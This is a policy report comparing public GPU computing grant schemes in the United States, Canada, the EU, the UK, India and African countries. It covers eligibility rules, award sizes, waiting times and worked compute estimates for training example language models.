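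The minimum does not stop Canadians from pre-training large models, because even the 7-billion-parameter example is well above it. It mainly affects groups doing fine-tuning and small experiments. Newcomers with small projects can use spare capacity to build the record of GPU use that counts in the competition, but they are still at a disadvantage because group size counts too. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada also requires lead applicants to be faculty members, while ACCESS lets graduate students lead Explore and Discover projects.

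Small institutions face a different difficulty with Maximize, the largest American awards, because preparing the performance tests takes experience and staff time that a large university can often supply from its own computing centre. The rule about other computers partly offsets this disadvantage, since a university with a big cluster has to explain why it is not enough, while a small college can report that it has none.

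### The case for and against residence rules

The main argument for reserving these machines for people who work in the country is that taxpayers pay for them and there is not enough time on them even for domestic researchers. A rule based on workplace is also fairly generous to foreigners, since a Chinese doctoral student at an American university can use ACCESS and most of NAIRR.

The rules are harder on international collaborations. A computer scientist in Nairobi who is building a Swahili model with colleagues in Texas could get an account on their ACCESS project, provided the Texas researchers have a real intellectual role in it. If the same team had a NAIRR award, the Nairobi scientist could not log in. The Texas researchers would have to run all the experiments, which would slow the work and give the Nairobi scientist less chance to learn how to train models.

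NAIRR's rule is stricter than export law, which allows ordinary remote use of American clusters. The rule also does little to keep knowledge in the United States, because projects have to make their results open and the Kenyan colleague could download the finished model like anyone else. The scarcity of computing time is a better justification, but an American team uses the same number of hours whether it or its partner submits the jobs.

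ACCESS also has security restrictions, which it tightened after a July 2025 NSF notice. Project leaders cannot add collaborators from organisations on any of several US government lists. One is the Entity List, which names organisations subject to special export restrictions, including the Harbin Institute of Technology. Some computing centres add their own restrictions.

The same changes excluded people in the United States without an institution, such as retired and self-employed researchers, who now cannot even join someone else's project. The argument about taxpayers does not justify this rule, because these researchers' taxes also help pay for the machines. A better reason is that a university can confirm who its researchers are, but the rule disadvantages independent researchers, who are among the least likely to have their own chips.

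## Computing grants in the European Union and the United Kingdom

European researchers can get free computing time from two large programs. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a body of the EU and participating countries, buys supercomputers jointly with governments and allocates part of the machines' time. The United Kingdom has the AI Research Resource. Both programs set a minimum request size for their larger awards, as Canada does, and run separate routes for small companies.

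### How EuroHPC divides its machines

Each EuroHPC supercomputer is in a national computing centre, and EuroHPC controls only part of the machine's computing time. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* gives this share as 35% on the smaller machines and up to 50% on the larger ones. The rest belongs to the host country and any other countries that helped pay for the machine.

States that host or pay for machines get more computing time. EuroHPC allocates half of LUMI, in Finland, and eleven countries share the other half according to how much each contributed. A Polish group can apply both to EuroHPC and for Poland's share of LUMI, while a Latvian group can apply only to EuroHPC because Latvia is not one of the eleven. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center used MareNostrum 5, which it hosts, to train ALIA-40B, a 40-billion-parameter open-weight model funded by the Spanish government.

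It is harder to tell whether host countries also win more of EuroHPC's own share. EuroHPC JU says a committee of scientists and engineers ranks Regular Access proposals on excellence, but its access guidance gives no totals by country. Researchers who already know a machine and its staff probably write better technical proposals for it.

EuroHPC oversees 19 AI Factories, which combine a supercomputer suited to AI with staff who help users. Thirteen "antennas" offer support elsewhere, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Gigafactories call* (2026).

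### EuroHPC's access routes

The sizes in this table come from *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025), a guide by IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre. Most of the waiting times come from the centre's later guide, *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*. EuroHPC measures scientists' awards in node-hours. Most of its GPU machines have four GPUs per node, so 20,000 node-hours is usually 80,000 GPU-hours.

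| Route | Intended users | Size of award | Length | Decision | Review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark | Anyone testing software | 200 to 2,500 node-hours | 3 months | 3 weeks | Technical check |
| Development | Anyone improving software | 800 to 4,500 node-hours | 12 months | 3 weeks | Technical check |
| AI for Science | Scientists, public bodies, companies in EU-funded projects | 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours | 6 months | 1 month after the deadline | Peer review |
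| Regular | Scientists and companies in any field | 20,000 to 1.8 million node-hours | 12 months | 4 months after the deadline | Peer review |
| Extreme Scale | Scientists and companies with very large projects | 100,000 to 3 million node-hours | 12 months | 6 months after the deadline | Peer review |
| Playground | Small companies and start-ups new to supercomputers | 5,000 GPU-hours | Up to 3 months | 2 working days | Technical check |
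| Fast Lane | Small companies and start-ups with experience | 10,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours | Up to 3 months | 4 working days | Technical check |
| Large Scale | Companies with large AI projects | 50,000 to 2.4 million GPU-hours | Up to 12 months | 2 weeks after the deadline | Expert panel |

The highest figures for Regular Access seem to apply to machines without GPUs. For GPUs, IT4Innovations gives a maximum of 100,000 node-hours on MareNostrum 5 and 220,000 on Germany's JUPITER, the largest EuroHPC machine.

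Companies get answers much sooner than scientists. A start-up that asks for 50,000 GPU-hours waits four working days and faces no peer review. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* limits such an award to a single machine. A company that wants more than 50,000 hours must apply through Large Scale, which has two deadlines a month. A university group asking for a similar amount must meet one of six deadlines a year and then wait up to a month.

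EuroHPC can defend the difference because start-ups may run out of money while they wait, and because it caps the company routes at 30% of its own share of machine time. But a doctoral student on a fixed contract also loses time by waiting. The technical check used for a company's 50,000 hours would presumably be enough for a university's too.

Under the rules in EuroHPC JU (2025), experts assess applications through the scientists' route for excellence, impact and the quality of the plan, but awards go out in the order in which applications arrived. A good proposal submitted on the last day could lose to a slightly weaker one submitted a month earlier. High demand can also make partitions of some machines unavailable.

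### Eligibility by country

Eligibility depends on where an applicant's institution is established. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Factories* lists 44 eligible countries and territories for machines bought under Horizon 2020, the EU's previous research programme. They are the 27 EU members and 17 others, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway, Israel, Türkiye, Ukraine and Tunisia, the only African country on the list. Newer machines are open to institutions in the EU and in countries associated with either Horizon Europe, the current research programme, or the Digital Europe Programme.

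EuroHPC's list of eligible countries does not follow the country groups in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. That rule would have set chip quotas for Switzerland, Poland and Tunisia, but researchers in those countries can apply to EuroHPC on the same terms as researchers in Germany.

A researcher in Nairobi or São Paulo can't apply alone, but a partner at an eligible institution can lead the project, run the jobs and share the results. Whether the outside researcher can log in depends partly on the computing centre. *EuroHPC Projects*, from CINECA, the Italian centre that runs Leonardo, warns applicants that centres may add their own restrictions. The partners need to settle this before applying, because a centre may accept the project but refuse access to one of its members.

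### The UK's AI Research Resource

The UK resource began with two machines. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, about half as many as the Alps supercomputer in Switzerland. Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, had 1,024 Intel GPUs with a combined peak speed of about 850 H100s. In June 2026 Cambridge launched Zenith, built with AMD and Dell. HTN, a health technology news site, reports that Zenith replaces Dawn and gives Cambridge six times the computing power. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* now lists only Isambard-AI and Zenith.

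| Route | Who can apply | GPU-hours | Length | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gateway | Researchers at any UK organisation | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | Open |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | Open |
| Innovator | Universities, companies and others | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | Closed in January 2026 |
| AI for Science call | Research and industry projects | 200,000 to 1 million | 6 months | Earlier call, for Isambard-AI or Dawn |
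| AI open access call | Universities, companies and others | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | Closed in July 2026 |

The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* gives the limits for the smaller routes and the requirement that projects take place in the UK and aim to benefit it. UKRI, the national research funding agency, gives the limits for the AI for Science call.

The UK government's *AI open access call* required the leader of a university project to be a lecturer or equivalent. Postdoctoral researchers below that level could join a project but not lead one, whereas graduate students in the United States can lead small ACCESS projects. Companies also had to pay part of their project's costs. For a small company's product development, computing time could be at most 45% of the total cost.

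UKRI expected applicants for the Innovator route to have already used Gateway or Rapid Access, which offer smaller awards. If they had not, it treated the first month as a trial before releasing all the hours. The open access call scored applicants on their previous use of GPUs.

Each applicant to the open access call also had to review up to five other proposals, and anyone who missed the review deadline forfeited their own application. Organisers assigned proposals so that reviewers' scores could not affect the ranking of their own projects. They then sorted the proposals into three tiers. Top-tier projects received computing hours first, and a partial lottery could decide which middle-tier projects received the remaining hours.

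With a lottery, the agency doesn't have to find volunteers. The agency also avoids asking reviewers to choose between proposals of similar quality, which they can't do reliably. But like the cuts to the largest ACCESS awards, a lottery is hardest on groups that need a lot of computing time for a single model.

### Demand in the UK

The UK's AI Research Resource had enough capacity at first. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) summarises a government-commissioned evaluation by the consultants London Economics. The evaluation found that 43 universities ran 414 projects in the early period. About two fifths of users said access had led to new innovations, products or services. These are users' own judgements, and unsuccessful applicants may have seen the programme differently.

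Start-ups soon wanted far more time than the machines could supply. Sovereign AI, a government-backed fund, offers the companies it supports up to a million GPU-hours each on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. In its first three months it received more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU-hours, as Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports. Isambard-AI can supply at most:

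5,448 chips × 8,760 hours ≈ 47.7 million GPU-hours a year

The start-ups' requests alone would fill the whole machine for 17 months. The fund took them as a sign of demand and doubled the computing time on offer. Some of the requests may be inflated, as requests in Canada probably are.

By comparison, the open access call had 8 million GPU-hours for all its projects, equal to two months of Isambard-AI's capacity. That was enough for fewer than six awards of the maximum size, or 160 of the minimum size. Salmon reports that demand was starting to look constrained by capacity, with Sovereign AI named as a main reason. University groups now share the machine with companies that have a separate access route.

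The government can also pause any open access project to make room for high-priority work or urgent national needs. A short pause inconveniences a group running small experiments, but it could prevent a group in the middle of a long training run from finishing before its award ends.

### Pre-training the 7-billion-parameter model

Suppose a university group wants to pre-train the smaller example model, which takes about 59,000 H100-hours. EuroHPC's AI for Science route is the natural choice, but the answer depends on the machine. MareNostrum 5 has four H100s per node, so the run takes:

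59,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 14,750 node-hours

That is below the route's minimum of 20,000. MeluXina, in Luxembourg, has older A100s that are about a third as fast, so the same run takes roughly 46,800 node-hours there and easily qualifies.

| Route | Size of the run | Does it fit? | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EuroHPC AI for Science, MareNostrum 5 | 14,750 node-hours | Only if the group asks for at least 20,000 | Within a month of the deadline |
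| EuroHPC AI for Science, MeluXina | 46,800 node-hours | Yes | Within a month of the deadline |
| UK AI open access call | 59,000 GPU-hours | Yes, just above the minimum of 50,000 | Projects could start about five weeks after the deadline |
| UK Gateway | 59,000 GPU-hours | No, the limit covers 17% of the run | No deadline for applications |

In *EuroHPC Compute Grant*, vantuan5644 describes how their team received 60,000 node-hours on MeluXina for six months through this route, with an estimated commercial value of $300,000. The award equals about 76,000 H100-hours, enough to train the example model with some time left for failed runs.

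A group that needs slightly less than the minimum for a large grant can end up with far less than it needs. At EuroHPC, scientists who need fewer than 20,000 node-hours are limited to Development Access, which offers at most 4,500. On MareNostrum 5 that is 18,000 H100-hours, less than a third of the run. In the UK, a group that needs 49,000 hours instead of 50,000 is limited to Gateway, which offers 10,000.

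The estimate of 59,000 GPU-hours is based on chips running at 40% of their peak speed. If the group's engineers raised that to 50%, the run would take about 47,000 hours, which is below the UK minimum. A sensible application would still qualify, because it would also include time for trial runs and a reserve for failures. On MareNostrum 5, the minimum of 80,000 GPU-hours is about a third more than the run needs, which leaves a reasonable reserve. The minimums do more harm to groups whose whole project is medium-sized, such as fine-tuning a large model many times.

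A start-up training the same model has an easier choice. It could get all 59,000 hours through Large Scale about two weeks after a deadline, or it could train on 1.7 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion, request 50,000 H100 hours and get a decision within four working days.

British university groups are eligible for EuroHPC, and a group that wants to start soon would do better to apply there because the UK's large calls are closed. EuroHPC's last AI for Science deadline of 2026 is 11 December.

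### Models trained on public awards

The larger example model, with 70 billion parameters, needs 4.4 million H100-hours. That is three times the largest UK award and nearly twice the limit of EuroHPC's Large Scale route. It would take 1.1 million node-hours on JUPITER, but IT4Innovations lists only 527,040 as available there, apparently for one round of Regular Access. Extreme Scale could in principle cover it, but the project would compete with projects from every other science and wait up to six months.

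BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers coordinated by the company Hugging Face, used a French national computing award to train BLOOM, one of the best-known open models. BLOOM was released in 2022 and has 176 billion parameters. Its final training run took about 1.08 million A100-hours on the Jean Zay supercomputer near Paris. Based on the chips' peak speeds, that equals about 340,000 H100-hours, so the UK's largest award would now cover four such runs. The run needed relatively little compute because BLOOM was trained on only about 366 billion tokens, far fewer than developers use for a model of that size today.

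EuroLLM-22B is an example of what a EuroHPC Extreme Scale award can support. The Portuguese company Unbabel, Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon, the University of Edinburgh and several partners trained it on 400 H100s of MareNostrum 5. Training its 22 billion parameters on about 4 trillion tokens would take roughly 370,000 H100-hours at 40% of peak throughput, close to the 400,000 GPU-hours of the smallest Extreme Scale award. The model covers all the EU's official languages, which commercial developers have had less reason to treat equally.

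EuroHPC has also begun to make much larger awards outside the ordinary routes. In December 2025 OpenEuroLLM (2025), a European project to build open multilingual models, announced that it had been awarded over 10 million GPU-hours on LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER and MareNostrum 5. It was the first AI project to get this "strategic access" at several centres. The total is similar to the computing time used for Switzerland's Apertus, but Apertus used a single machine, Alps, with one kind of chip. OpenEuroLLM has to divide its work among four sites, and the chips in LUMI and Leonardo are much slower than an H100. It could train several moderate-sized models in parallel more easily than one very large model.

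The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge* describes a competition aimed at large models. Its single winner would get up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year. Applicants need experience relevant to models with at least 400 billion parameters. At least one company under EU control must take part, and universities may join as partners.

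A count by Stylianou, of the Cypriot competence centre EuroCC, gives a rough idea of the prize. In 2024 EuroHPC's machines had 43,476 GPUs, before JUPITER opened. For a year, 2.5% of them would provide:

43,476 × 0.025 × 8,760 ≈ 9.5 million GPU-hours

That would be enough, even on slower chips, for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. A 400-billion-parameter model that used all its parameters for every token would be much harder to fit, because training it on 8 trillion tokens would take about 13.5 million H100-hours.

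### Very large sites or many smaller ones

In 2025, the European Commission planned up to five far bigger sites, called AI gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. EuroHPC invited bids in July 2026. If the chips were H100s, one gigafactory running at 40% of peak could train the 70-billion-parameter example in less than two days. *AIGF Tender Specifications* (2026) lists technical quality, impact, financial feasibility and the hourly price per AI chip among the scoring criteria. The gigafactories would be commercial businesses as well as public infrastructure, so researchers' access would depend on how much computing time public bodies buy and whom they give it to.

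The UK is taking a similar course on a smaller scale. In its *Expression of Interest* (2026), the science ministry, DSIT, sought a single host for a £750 million AI supercomputer that should start up in 2028 and eventually need 20 to 30 megawatts. Much of the money would go to chips specialised for running models rather than training them. The ministry wanted a host with experience of large national machines, partly because the hardware will be new and hard to operate. Few universities could supply either the power or the staff.

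The strongest argument for concentrating chips in one machine is that training a large model needs many linked chips. The first stage of the UK resource cost £250 million for the equivalent of about 6,300 H100s, or about £40,000 each. At that price, £750 million would buy the equivalent of 18,750 H100s. The table compares one machine of that size with an equal division among the 43 universities that used the resource.

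| | One site, 18,750 H100s | Each of 43 sites, 436 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7-billion-parameter example | 3 hours | 6 days |
| 70-billion-parameter example | 10 days | 14 months |

If the money were divided among the universities, each could pre-train the smaller model but could not train the larger one in a reasonable time. This calculation overstates what the small sites could do, because it leaves out the cost of 43 buildings and 43 teams of engineers.

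However, most research does not involve pre-training a large model. Salmon also describes a demand study by the consultants Technopolis. Almost half of the users surveyed had access to local or private clusters. National facilities provided just under a third of academic usage, even though the survey probably over-represented people who use them. References to AI grew fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200% over five years. Technopolis concluded that future demand would be "distributed, not concentrated in a small number of domains".

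That finding is about academic subjects, not where computers are located. One machine can serve historians and physicists at 43 universities over the internet, as Isambard-AI and Dawn did. The finding therefore supports spending on training and small awards more clearly than it supports buying a cluster for every campus.

The study's estimate of total demand deserves less weight. Technopolis put current British demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, enough to keep about four million H100s running constantly, and said national programmes met about 15% of it. That 15% would be at least 5 billion hours, a hundred times what Isambard-AI can supply. Either the total is far too high or the 15% measures something else, such as the share of usage among people who answered the survey. The forecast of 1.1 trillion hours by 2031 uses the same figures as its starting point.

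Control is a better argument for local clusters. A university with its own 436 chips can start a job immediately, let a doctoral student lead it and decide for itself whether a foreign partner may log in. A university using a national machine depends on deadlines, minimum request sizes and ministers' priorities. Hardware at large sites also becomes outdated. Between November 2025 and November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world ranking of supercomputers, and Cambridge replaced Dawn less than three years after it opened.

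Governments could keep the large sites and give universities more control over who uses them, for example by reserving blocks of time for each university to distribute. The UK's gap between 10,000 and 50,000 GPU-hours would be a good place to start. An allocation of 2 million hours, about 4% of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity, would cover 80 projects of 25,000 hours each.

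## Access to computing in India and African countries

The American, Canadian and European programmes give researchers free time on machines that public bodies own or help to buy. India's government instead negotiates hourly prices with private data centres and pays part of each user's bill. Most researchers in African countries have no national programme of comparable size, so they depend on donors, companies and partners abroad.

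### How the IndiaAI Mission works

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹103.7 billion, about $1.25 billion at the time. Companies bid to supply GPUs at the lowest hourly price, and users order time through a government portal. The original target was 10,000 GPUs, and PIB's *Semiconductor and AI Revolution* (2026), a release from the government's press office, puts the total at more than 45,000 in June 2026. According to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), the 18,693 GPUs from the first round of bidding included 12,896 H100s and 1,480 H200s.

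IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* lists a server with eight H100s at ₹1,224 an hour in March 2026, or ₹153 per chip. The government told the Rajya Sabha (2025) that it pays 40% of the cost for eligible users. They therefore pay about ₹92, or roughly a dollar, per chip per hour, which matches the subsidised H100 price in Lokmat Times (2025). The average across all chip types is about ₹65.

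This is cheap, but an Indian professor still has to find the other 60%. For the 7-billion-parameter example, the professor's share would be:

59,000 H100-hours × ₹92 ≈ ₹5.4 million

Researchers must also meet IndiaAI's eligibility criteria. According to *Are You Eligible?*, they can qualify with 150 citations, an h-index of 5 (five papers with at least five citations each) or a paper in an AI-related journal with an impact factor above 2.5. The journal criterion suits AI poorly because the field's main venues are conferences, which have no impact factor. One way for students to qualify is to hold an IndiaAI fellowship.

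The portal automatically approves requests for fewer than 5,000 GPU-hours, according to IndiaAI. That is more than enough to fine-tune a small model but only 8% of the GPU-hours for the 7-billion-parameter run. Larger requests go to a committee, which takes applications until the 25th of each month and publishes decisions on the 10th of the next, so applicants wait two to six weeks.

### Many chips, few hours

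By August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects for a total of 9.3 million GPU-hours. That averages 39,000 hours per project, two thirds of what the 7-billion-parameter example needs. The total is also very small for 45,000 chips, which could supply it in less than nine days if they all ran continuously.

The total probably leaves out the companies that the government selected to build large models, since one of them, Sarvam AI, alone received about twice as many hours. Adding Sarvam's award still brings the hours to only 7% of what 45,000 chips can supply in a year.

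The government usually describes these chips as "onboarded", which means that a company has agreed to supply them at a set price. The government has not necessarily paid for them. veda.ng, citing a parliamentary annex, reports that the agency running the mission had received only ₹4.0 billion, or 3.9% of the budget, by February 2026.

Reports on demand for GPUs in India conflict. In October 2026 a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India", and that suppliers would probably be encouraged to sell GPU time to customers abroad at commercial rates. Two weeks later, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) described Indian AI companies struggling to get chips, memory and power. Both reports can be true if the available chips are the wrong type, or if users cannot afford their share of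 the cost or reserve enough chips for long enough.

The government has changed the terms of its latest round, for 10,000 more GPUs. It will buy five years of GPU time in advance from the winning bidders and distribute it as people apply. This will guarantee suppliers an income and give the government a stronger reason to make sure people use the chips.

### Selected developers and everyone else

The government held a separate competition for model developers and chose 20 proposals from 506 applications. Sarvam, a Bengaluru company, was selected first. Indian Startup News' *Sarvam AI to receive access to more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs* reports that it was to get 4,096 H100s for six months. That is about 18 million GPU-hours, enough to train the 70-billion-parameter example four times.

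Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* values Sarvam's subsidy at ₹987 million, or 40% of the project's cost. The government later offered selected developers a full subsidy and kept the subsidy at 40% for other work. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* describes a government plan to convert its support for Sarvam into shares in the company.

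Universities can win these awards too. The largest, about ₹9.9 billion, went to BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, which told Business Today (2025) that most of the money would go on computing. So the main division is between the 20 selected teams and everyone else, and most academics are in the second group. *IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem* (2026) gives a breakdown of the ordinary projects in March 2026:

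| Users | Projects |
| --- | --- |
| Government bodies | 78 |
| Start-ups and small companies | 76 |
| Academics and researchers | 27 |
| Students | 5 |
| Early-stage researchers | 4 |

### What Indian teams have trained

The table estimates pre-training compute for three Indian models with the usual formula, counting only active parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | H100-hours at 40% of peak |
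| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BharatGen Param-1 | 2.9 billion | 5 trillion | 8.7 × 10^22 | 61,000 |
| Sarvam 30B | 30 billion, 2.4 billion active | 16 trillion | 2.3 × 10^23 | 162,000 |
| Sarvam 105B | 105 billion, about 10 billion active | 12 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 505,000 |

Before BharatGen won its large award, it released Param-1, which took about as much compute as the 7-billion-parameter example. It released a 17-billion-parameter model in February 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *Sarvam AI And BharatGen Unveil Their Latest AI Models* (2026). Another selected company, Gnani.ai, has launched a 5-billion-parameter speech model and told Outlook Business that it planned versions with 14 billion and then 70 billion parameters.

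Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* states that the company trained both models from scratch in India on the mission's chips. By these estimates, the two pre-training runs used about 4% of the GPU-hours in the award. Failed runs, smaller experiments and later training stages would add a lot to that figure, and the chips may have arrived late or run well below 40% of their peak. Still, the size of the award probably did not keep Sarvam from training a larger model.

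Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gave the larger model 18 points on its general index, up from 8 for an earlier Sarvam model built on a French model. Sarvam reports that its 105B model won 90% of Indian-language comparisons with other models. The company designed that test and used a Google model as the judge, so an independent test would be more convincing.

### What academic users want

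The best account of the scheme from the academic side is *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026), which draws on interviews with a handful of users and consultants rather than a survey. Omprakash Subbarao heads the research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, the Bangalore institute whose Cray supercomputer never arrived. He said the low price gave researchers a real alternative to cloud services priced in dollars, but that many of the chips suit running models better than training them. He also said that researchers need service they can plan around, and that AIRAWAT, an older public AI machine, had broken down in the past. He added that first-come, first-served access would favour institutions with staff who know how to write proposals.

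Cloud consultant Abhijeet Kate said leases last at most seven days, which makes fine-tuning risky. The limit would be a much bigger problem for pre-training, because the 7-billion-parameter example takes 38 days on 64 H100s. A group would have to renew its lease five times and might find that the chips were no longer available.

Subbarao would give researchers in safety and Indian languages a basic allocation with little paperwork. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY would concentrate the chips on a few strong teams, because the benefits of scale grow quickly in large-model research. India has enough unused capacity to do both. Giving 1,000 researchers 5,000 H100-hours each would cost ₹765 million at the March 2026 price, less than 1% of the mission's budget.

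More chips would not solve the shortage of text in Indian languages. In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) argues that computing gets cheaper every year without government help, while good Indian data does not. Computing takes up more than 40% of the mission's budget. His argument is stronger for planning the next five years than for helping a doctoral student who needs chips now.

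### India under the American chip rules

An Indian university needs no American licence to buy H100s. As Morrison Foerster explains, the November 2026 rule requires licences for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and five other countries. India is not among them. The H100s and H200s from the mission's first round alone have a combined TPP of about 228 million, or 29% of the quota that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have given India through 2027.

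The limit on remote access could affect India if Indian suppliers start renting computing time to customers abroad. A data centre in Mumbai that rents more than 758 H100s to Chinese companies would need a licence for the hardware, and Indian researchers who use it could suffer if it lost access to new chips. Nvidia's own checks on buyers may cause delays sooner. *New rules of AI chip access* (Singal, 2026) describes a reported screening system that could slow orders from Indian start-ups and small cloud companies.

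### African access to chips

The most quoted figure on African access to computing is that only 5% of the continent's AI practitioners had the computing power they needed. The UN Development Programme reported it in 2024, using data from Zindi, a company that runs online data science competitions. Practitioners might wait six days to see the result of a change to a model, compared with 30 minutes in the richest countries. These figures describe people who enter online competitions, many of them students or self-taught, so they are a poor guide to access in university laboratories. Need is also hard to measure, because people plan bigger projects when they have more chips. But access would still be poor even if the figures greatly overstated the gap.

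Some African countries have public machines. South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing in Cape Town gives the country's academics free time on Lengau, a supercomputer from 2016 built mainly from ordinary processors. Morocco's Mohammed VI Polytechnic University opened its Toubkal supercomputer in 2021. Both machines are mainly for simulations. The Cape Town centre has also passed on parts of retired American and European supercomputers to universities in southern and eastern Africa. These parts are good for teaching people to run a cluster but nearly useless for training a modern language model.

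Newer hardware is mostly commercial. In March 2025 Cassava Technologies, a company with data centres in several African countries, announced plans to install 3,000 Nvidia GPUs in South Africa, then 12,000 more over three to four years in South Africa, Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. It put the investment at up to $720 million, or $48,000 per GPU if that covers all 15,000 and $60,000 if it covers only the later 12,000. In May 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced plans for a $1 billion geothermal-powered data centre in Kenya. Researchers would use both companies' facilities as ordinary customers.

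Donors and technology companies offer smaller amounts of support. Britain, Canada, the Gates Foundation and others announced an £80 million programme for AI in Africa in 2023, partly for university laboratories. Google lends its AI chips to researchers in many countries through its TPU Research Cloud. Such gifts can be enough for one model, but credits expire, and a group cannot hire a doctoral student for four years based on a six-month donation.

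### InkubaLM

Lelapa AI, a South African company, trained the language model InkubaLM with cloud credits donated by Microsoft's AI for Good Lab and released it in 2024. Lelapa's researchers have close ties to Masakhane, a volunteer network for African-language technology. The model has about 0.4 billion parameters and covers Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, isiXhosa and isiZulu, as well as English and French. The developers wanted it to run on cheap hardware.

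They had 2.4 billion tokens of text, of which 1.9 billion were in the five African languages. One pass through this data takes:

6 × (0.42 × 10^9) × (2.4 × 10^9) ≈ 6 × 10^18 FLOP

A single H100 could do the computation for training InkubaLM in about four hours. Even if the real project took a hundred times as long, it would fit within the smallest American award. A larger model would have had too little text to learn from, since InkubaLM had only about six tokens per parameter, compared with nearly 300 for the 7-billion-parameter example. Lack of data therefore limited InkubaLM's size at least as much as lack of chips.

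Adapting a large foreign model is the main alternative. In 2025, researchers at Princeton University made Lugha-Llama by training Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 10 billion more tokens, mostly in African languages. By the usual formula, the final training run would take about 340 H100-hours and cost under $700 at $2 an hour. But the Princeton team already had a cluster for all the experiments before that run, while a group in Kampala would have had to find the chips first.

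### Which obstacles come first

The United States does not require a licence to export advanced chips to Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Ghana or Morocco. Exports to Egypt need one, and licence applications for countries under an American arms embargo, such as Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, face a presumption of denial. In these countries, the performance threshold restricts the purchase of even one server. Elsewhere, buyers would run out of money long before they reached any American limit. A server with eight H100s costs around $300,000, so the 1,700 chips a year that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed one buyer without a licence would cost about $64 million.

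The UN Development Programme calculated that a GPU costs 75% of average yearly income per person in Kenya, 31 times the share in Germany. Value-added tax can add 16% in Kenya and 15% in South Africa for buyers without an exemption. In India, an industry source in Business Standard (2026) blames import duties of 20% to 28% on GPU servers for rental prices nearly 40% above those of rival hubs. Even if the server were the only cost, a 28% duty could not explain the whole gap, so cutting the duty would narrow the gap but not close it.

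**Electricity.** A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so training the 7-billion-parameter example on one would use roughly 75,000 kilowatt-hours. At $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $15,000, far less than the $118,000 it would cost to rent the chips. Unreliable supply is a harder problem than price. South Africa had power cuts on most days of 2023, and a cut during training can erase all the work since the model was last saved. Universities that can afford batteries and generators can avoid this.

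Cloud companies charge in dollars. Between June 2023 and the end of 2024, the naira fell from about 470 to about 1,500 to the dollar, so the price of the same $118,000 run rose from 55 million naira to 177 million. From 2022, Nigerian banks also limited foreign spending on ordinary cards to as little as $20 a month, so a researcher with enough naira in a grant account could still be unable to pay the bill. India's scheme avoids these problems by charging in rupees. An African programme could also charge in local currency, without buying any chips.

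Residence rules prevent a Nigerian university from leading a project on the American, Canadian, British or EuroHPC machines, whatever the project's size or cost. African-language research therefore often relies on people who have moved abroad. The University of British Columbia, for example, used Canadian public computing for Serengeti, a model that covers 517 African languages. Such work is valuable, but the skills and later grants tend to stay in Canada.

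American cloud companies have data centres in South Africa but usually install their newest chips in the United States and Europe first. This matters little for training, because a team in Nairobi can run a job in Frankfurt and download the result. It matters more for medical records that are not allowed to leave the country, and for services that have to answer users quickly.

In most of these cases, a lack of money would limit researchers before an export threshold did. The exceptions are embargoed countries, where more money would not help, and grant programmes that exclude the applicant's country.

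### Proposals for shared international computing

Several proposals would pool money across borders:

| Proposal | Proposed or committed budget | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "CERN for AI", from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations | €30 billion to €35 billion over three years | Proposed in January 2025 |
| RAISE, a European resource for AI in science | €107 million | Pilot launched in November 2025 |
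| Africa AI Fund | $60 billion | Target announced in Kigali in April 2025 |
| UN global fund for AI | $3 billion | Requested by the UN Secretary-General in February 2026 |

Of the four, only RAISE started with committed public money, and it is meant for European science. The two funds that would help African researchers most began as targets, and both would have to cover training, data and companies as well as chips. If a tenth of the UN's $3 billion were spent on hardware at Britain's cost of about $50,000 per H100-equivalent, it would buy 6,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the Isambard-AI supercomputer has. That would make a very large difference to African universities, but it would be a small amount if every developing country shared it.

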